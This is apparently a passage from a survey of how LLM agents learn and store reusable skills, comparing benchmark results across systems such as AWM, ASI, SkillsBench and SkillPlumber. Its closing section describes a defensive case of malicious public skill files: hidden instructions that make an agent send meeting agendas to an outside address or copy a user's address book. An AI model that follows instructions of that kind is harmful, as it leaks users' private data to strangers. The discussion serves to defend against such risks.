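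These conditions were harder than Voyager's own. Each game began in a new world with an empty inventory, and the agent couldn't continue after dying. The test also covered only one library and showed the agent a long list of skills, whereas the original Voyager retrieves five for each task. It therefore tested Voyager's habit of adding a new function for every situation more than it tested the original agent. In the original test, the library reduced the number of rounds the agent needed in a new world, but in Crafter a library built the same way gave the agent no advantage.

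## Do skills that agents write for themselves help?

Self-written skills help when the agent has tested them on real tasks and later tasks are similar to those. When a model writes a skill before attempting any task, the agent usually does no better than it would without the skill, and sometimes does clearly worse. Most studies since Voyager fit this pattern, but their tasks and models differ so much that few studies test another's results.

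### From an attempt to a stored skill

Most systems after Voyager follow some version of the same cycle. Suppose the calendar assistant has just moved three meetings to Friday.

1. **Attempt.** The assistant carries out the task, and the harness keeps a record of every call and result.
2. **Extract.** A model reads the record and writes a general version, with parameters in place of Ana's id and Friday's date.
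3. **Test.** The harness runs the new version on another case, ideally in a copy of the calendar so that nobody gets a false invitation.
4. **Store.** If the test succeeds, the harness saves the skill with a description.
5. **Retrieve.** When a later request resembles the description, the agent gets the skill.
6. **Revise.** If the skill fails, a model edits or deletes it.

The systems differ most in the test, and some skip it.

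A learned skill can take three forms. It can be a typed function, such as `move_meeting`, which the agent calls. It can be a written procedure, which the agent reads and then carries out with ordinary calls. It can also be a check that runs while the agent works. For example, this check would stop the model from lengthening Leo's meeting without searching again, a mistake described earlier:

```python
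def should_activate(history, call):
    return (call.name == "create_event"
            and "attendee_id" in call.arguments
            and not slot_was_offered(history, call.arguments))

def intervene(history, call):
    wanted = call.arguments
    return ToolCall("find_free_slots", date=wanted["date"],
                    duration_minutes=wanted["duration_minutes"],
                    attendee_id=wanted["attendee_id"])
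```

If `find_free_slots` never offered that time for a meeting of that length, the check replaces the booking with a new search.

### Learning on websites

Much of the early evidence comes from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. A program checks each result. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave these tasks to a GPT-4 agent one after another. After each task, a language model judged from the record whether the agent had succeeded. If so, a model extracted short procedures, such as how to find a place by its name, and added them to the agent's prompt for later tasks on the same site. Later procedures built on earlier ones, so the procedure for finding a place's zip code began with the steps for finding the place.

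The agent solved 35.5% of the tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best published agent that used no human-written procedures. The published agent also read more of each page. When the researchers gave it the same page format as their own agent, it solved 15.0%, which makes the gain 20.5 points in the closer comparison. Some of this gain comes from tasks that are nearly the same, because WebArena generates many tasks from templates. With only one task per template, the gap was 12.7 points (33.2% against 20.5%).

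Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) stores procedures without running them first, and the researchers found that wrong ones made later results worse. They also used a second benchmark, Mind2Web, to test whether procedures carry over to unfamiliar kinds of website. With procedures picked at random from other sites, the agent chose the right next step 32.6% of the time, compared with 18.6% for an earlier agent, but it completed only 0.7% of whole tasks, compared with 1.0% for the earlier agent.

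*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) had an agent practise before it saw any test tasks. On each site, GPT-4o proposes a short skill and attempts it, and a model judges the attempt. If the attempt succeeds, GPT-4o turns it into a Python function that operates the browser. SkillWeaver then tests the function, using inputs made up by a model if the function needs any, and GPT-4o debugs it if it fails. The agent practises for 160 rounds per site.

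*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter test, called Agent Skill Induction (ASI). When a model judges a task successful, ASI writes functions and rewrites the record of the task to use them. It then deletes every ordinary action after the last function call. Otherwise the record might end by sending the answer the agent had already found, and the test would pass even if the functions did nothing. The agent reruns the shortened record and finishes the task. ASI stores a function only if a model judges the result correct, the rerun used at least one new function, and every function call changed the page. Functions passed in 15.6% of cases, whereas AWM added new procedures in 31.4%.

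The table gives WebArena scores. Only comparisons within a row are fair, since the agents and models differ.

| System | Model doing the tasks | Without learned skills | With learned skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | GPT-4 | 15.0% | 35.5% |
| AWM, rerun by the ASI team | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| ASI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 40.4% |
| SkillWeaver | GPT-4o | 22.6% | 29.8% |
| SkillWeaver, with GPT-4o's skills | GPT-4o mini | 9.2% | 14.1% |

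AWM's gain fell from 20.5 points with GPT-4 to 3.6 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably in part because the newer model could already do more of the tasks. ASI's lead over AWM seems to come both from testing the skills and from making them functions the agent can call. When the researchers put ASI's tested functions in the prompt as reference text, the agent often tried to call them anyway and failed, and it scored 3.7 points below ASI.

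SkillWeaver's skills also helped a weaker model, as the last row shows. They don't transfer to other websites, because the agent has to explore each site separately. Some of ASI's functions do transfer. A product search learned on the simulated shop worked on real shops, but the agent had to revise or replace functions that depended on one site's layout.

On 57 tasks across four live websites, SkillWeaver's skills raised the success rate, as judged by hand, from 40.2% to 56.2%. On the car site, the rate stayed at 11.1%. The skills brought the agent to the right page in four of that site's nine tasks, but it failed at the last steps, which required visual judgement. Practising on live sites can also have real effects. For example, a calendar assistant that practised `send_message` on the real address book would text the user's contacts. Zheng and colleagues therefore told the agent not to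 create accounts or contact people, and checked every action before it ran.

### Expert skills and self-written skills

SteP, an earlier agent that follows 14 procedures written by human experts, solved 33.0% of WebArena tasks, compared with 35.5% for AWM and 29.8% for SkillWeaver. The agents differed in more than their skills, so this is only a rough comparison of expert and learned skills. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested expert and learned instruction skills with the same agents. Their 87 tasks come from eight fields, and most would take a specialist one to four hours. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on every task, with and without the task's expert-written skills.

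| Field | Gain in points | Expert skills | No skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
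| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Overall, expert skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. Skills helped most when a task depended on a specific procedure that models rarely know. For a flood-risk task, the skill gave the statistical distribution that US government hydrologists use and the code to fit it. Agents passed 1.9% of the time without the skill and 68.5% with it.

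These gains are an optimistic estimate for skills in general, because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Agents still did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. In some of these cases, the skill prescribed a complicated method where a simple one would have worked.

For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills. One session received the task and Anthropic's skill-creator, an instruction skill for writing other skills, and was told not to solve the task. A new session then attempted the task with only the resulting skills.

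| Agent | No skills | Self-written | Expert-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Li and colleagues read a small set of runs with extreme results to look for causes. In ten of twelve, the agent never opened or mentioned the skills. An unread skill can't make an agent worse, so this explains only why the skills didn't help. In the Claude Code runs, both sessions shared one trial, and on one task the trial ended while the agent was still writing the skill.

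Some skills were also wrong. For a task about a 3D scan, the self-written skill gave the measurements in millimetres, and the agent trusted it and got the object's mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later decided to accept the millimetre reading too, so this case is weaker evidence than it first seemed. In one task the self-written skill won easily, but only because the agent had written it while looking at the app it would later have to fix. The skill named the faulty parts, so it largely gave away the answer.

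The first version of SkillsBench found a smaller loss. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that agents scored 1.3 points lower with self-written skills than with no skills, averaged over seven combinations. The tasks and models have changed since then, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but neither version found a benefit.

Expert skills also help less in realistic conditions. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports tests on 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. Success fell substantially across three setups: one that forced the agent to load the expert skills, one that let it choose, and one that mixed them with distracting skills from a collection of 34,000.

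### Revising a skill after it fails

The self-written skills in SkillsBench never had a trial run. *Evolve Where It Matters* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of trial runs with a system called SkillPlumber. A model first writes a skill without attempting the task. If the agent then fails, a second model labels each of the skill's instructions as followed, ignored or not relevant to that run, without knowing whether the run succeeded. The agent's own model uses these labels to revise the skill, and a fresh agent tries again, for up to five rounds.

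The labels matter because the two kinds of failure need different repairs. If the calendar assistant ignored "Never book after 15:00 on a Friday", the instruction may only need clearer wording. If the assistant followed an instruction and still failed, the instruction itself may be wrong. With GPT-5.5, SkillPlumber repaired 24 of the 52 SkillsBench tasks that had failed at first, compared with 19 without the labels.

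The table shows how many tasks each version solved, out of 207 from three benchmarks. SkillRevise is an earlier system that reads the whole failed run and rewrites the skill.

| Skill | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 85 | 73 |
| Self-written, before any attempt | 90 | 90 | 71 |
| Revised by SkillRevise | 124 | 128 | 105 |
| Revised by SkillPlumber | 143 | 146 | 134 |

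The untested skills gave almost no benefit here, which is a better result than in SkillsBench but leads to the same advice. The large gains from revision should be discounted somewhat, because the agent gets several attempts and stops at the first success. On SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 solved 35 of 87 tasks on its first attempt with the untested skill. When Tan and colleagues ran it five more times with the same skill, it solved 48 at least once, compared with 59 for SkillPlumber. More than half of the improvement could therefore have come from trying again.

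For a cleaner measure, the researchers ran each final skill three more times on the 52 tasks that had initially failed. On average, 22.0 tasks passed with SkillPlumber's skills and 7.0 with the untested first drafts. SkillRevise had seemed to repair 17 tasks, but an average of only 7.3 passed in the reruns, hardly more than with the first drafts.

SkillPlumber revises each skill on the same task it is later scored on, so the results apply to someone who repeats one job every week and provide little evidence about new jobs. The skills do carry over to other models to some extent. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 17 of the 52 tasks with skills that GPT-5.5 had revised, compared with 9 using its own first drafts and 26 using skills it had revised itself.

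### When agents retrieve a skill and ignore it

A good skill is useless if the agent doesn't apply it. Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, gave 17 models a search tool over small fixed libraries of skills for programming and mathematics, so these skills were not self-written. Each model attempted every task twice, once with the search tool and once without. For the *n* tasks on which a model retrieved a skill, they calculated

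$$\text{effect} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

where *b* counts the tasks that the model solved only with the search tool, and *c* those that it solved only without it. If a model retrieved skills for 50 tasks, gained 5 and lost 10, the effect would be −10 points.

A common alternative is to compare tasks where the model retrieved a skill with tasks where it didn't. This can mislead, because models choose when to search and may do so on easier tasks. The two methods often differed even in the direction of the effect they showed. The first two rows use samples of 80 short programming exercises.

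| Model and test | Retrieved tasks against other tasks | Same tasks with and without skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, programming | +31.6 | −9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, programming | +6.2 | −15.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, mathematics | +14.2 | −39.4 |
| Qwen3 235B, a second programming test | −7.0 | +15.5 |

Cho and Park had GPT-5.5 examine 85 cases in which DeepSeek or Gemini solved a task without skills and failed it after retrieving one. Most often, the answer showed no sign that the model had used the skill. DeepSeek also sometimes left fragments of its tool call in the final answer.

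They then replaced the skills with other text. The effect on DeepSeek was −15.9 points with the real skills, −15.1 with irrelevant ones and −10.2 with meaningless filler. For Gemini, the effects were −17.9, −15.4 and −5.0. Some of the harm therefore comes from interrupting the task to search and adding text to the prompt, whatever the text contains. Most of these models are small or older, and short exercises leave little for a skill to add, so skills may not cause similar losses on the long specialist tasks in SkillsBench.

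### Skills that step in during the task

If agents ignore written advice, the harness can apply it for them. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes HASP, which stores skills as checks like the one for Leo's meeting. In each check, one function detects a risky situation and another changes the agent's next action or adds a warning. For example, if the agent is about to give a final answer too early, a check can make it read a source first. A model writes the checks from training-task failures that the agent later recovered from.

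Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 31.2% of questions that require several web searches when it had no skills, 20.5% with written skills in its prompt and 51.0% with HASP's checks. When a stronger model chose among the checks that applied, the score rose to 56.2%. On mathematics, the checks raised the score only from 34.2% to 35.9%. Many of the search errors were bad habits that a rule can catch, such as repeating a query, but a rule is less useful when the model can't do the reasoning. A stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B would probably make fewer of these search errors and so gain less from the checks.

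### A model trained to write skills

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFM*, replaced the library search with a small system that writes a new skill for each task. To build its training data, an agent attempted the training tasks and a model summarised the successful runs as skills. An encoder turns each skill into a vector, and a second network learns which vectors go with which tasks. For a new task *q*, this network starts from random noise ε and calculates the vector in a single step:

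$$\hat z = \frac{\epsilon - u(\epsilon, q)}{\lVert \epsilon - u(\epsilon, q) \rVert}$$

Here *u* is the network's estimate of how far to move the noise. A decoder turns the vector into written instructions, which an unchanged agent reads.

On the household simulation ALFWorld, an agent running Qwen3-8B with these skills completed 82.1% of tasks in familiar rooms and 84.3% in new ones. It completed 43.6% and 47.0% without skills, and 52.9% and 56.0% with an ordinary written skill in its prompt. Those comparison figures come from an earlier paper, so some of the gap may reflect different settings. The skills also improved the results of agents running GPT, Llama and Mistral models by 21.5 to 43.4 points.

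Badly matched skills made the agent perform worse. When the researchers removed the network that picks the vector, the system still wrote skills, but the agent completed only 25.0% and 23.1% of the tasks, far fewer than with no skills. ALFWorld has only six kinds of chore, so every test task closely resembles some of the training tasks. On a web-shopping test, where products and requests vary much more, SkillFM's success rate was 20.0%.

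### Why the results disagree

Differences in **feedback** explain much of the disagreement. In SkillsBench, the model wrote its skills before attempting the task and got no verdict afterwards. AWM, ASI and SkillWeaver start from attempts that a model judged successful, and SkillPlumber uses a program's verdict. Tan and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence because it tested untested and revised skills with the same models and tasks.

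Testing a new skill helps even when the agent already gets feedback on the original attempt. AWM and ASI both learn from runs that a model judged successful, but only ASI reruns the task with the new skill. ASI stored skills about half as often as AWM and scored 4.1 points higher.

**Similarity between tasks** inflates many of the gains. AWM kept only part of its gain when each task template appeared only once. ALFWorld repeats the same six kinds of chore, and SkillPlumber is scored on the task it practised. The calendar assistant would probably benefit from a `move_meeting` skill, because people move meetings every week, but would gain little from a skill for planning one wedding.

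**What the model already knows** limits how much a skill can help. An expert's skill adds little if the model can already do the task, as in much of software engineering. When the agent writes the skill itself, it can't add a method the model has never learned, unless attempts at the task reveal it. For example, an agent that doesn't know how hydrologists estimate floods won't write that method into a skill before starting. But it can learn by trial and error that a website's search button is hidden behind a menu, which may be why learned skills have done well on websites.

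### Keeping a library in order

Duplicates build up when an agent saves a new skill for every small variation, as Voyager did with its log-collecting functions in Crafter. SkillFM deletes skills whose vectors are nearly the same. In HASP, a candidate must first run without errors on sample situations, and then a stronger model scores it from 0 to 1. It needs 0.60 if it improves on an existing category of check and 0.75 if it starts a new one, because each new category gives the agent more to choose from. Letting the library grow added little, raising the score on the web questions from 59.3% to 60.3% for a version of the agent that also trained on corrected runs.

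**Changed interfaces** break skills that worked when the agent stored them. A stored program calls typed skills by name and with fixed parameters, so it can fail if one of them is removed. More than a fifth of the original skills had disappeared from the latest releases of the MCP servers described earlier. A page can also change while a skill runs. Wang and colleagues turned AWM's procedures into single actions, and one for booking flights failed because the site responded to "New York" with a list of airports. The fixed sequence had no step for choosing an airport, whereas an agent working click by click would have seen the list.

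**Stored mistakes**, such as a skill that passed its test by luck, can do more harm than single errors because the agent repeats them. On the tasks that SkillRevise appeared to have repaired, its skills passed again in only 41.2% of reruns, compared with 86.1% for SkillPlumber's. A harness could run each new skill several times before storing it, though this multiplies the compute needed for testing. SkillDAG, the skill graph described earlier, logs every change so that a developer can undo a bad one. Before the agent changes a link between two skills, it sees a preview with the pair's history, and it must give a reason and the record of the run that supports the change. A single run can justify a change, however, so a lucky run can still add a wrong link.

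Using skills from **public collections** also brings in other people's mistakes. Li and colleagues counted about two million instruction skills in the spring of 2026, up from 37,000 in January. They removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of distinct skills is lower. On a 12-point scale for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, public skills averaged 6.2, compared with 10.1 for those in SkillsBench.

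None of those four criteria covers safety. A clear, complete skill with good examples could still include a script that copies the user's address book to a stranger. About 60% of the public skills that Li and colleagues could download contain only a SKILL.md file, so they have no hidden scripts, but they could still contain harmful instructions. For example, a `team-meetings` skill from a public site could include an instruction to send each agenda to an outside address as well. Someone should read the whole file before installing such a skill, because the agent chooses skills by their descriptions and the harmful line could be anywhere in the text. The harness can also limit the damage by allowing `send_message` to reach only ids in the user's address book, whatever the skill's instructions are.
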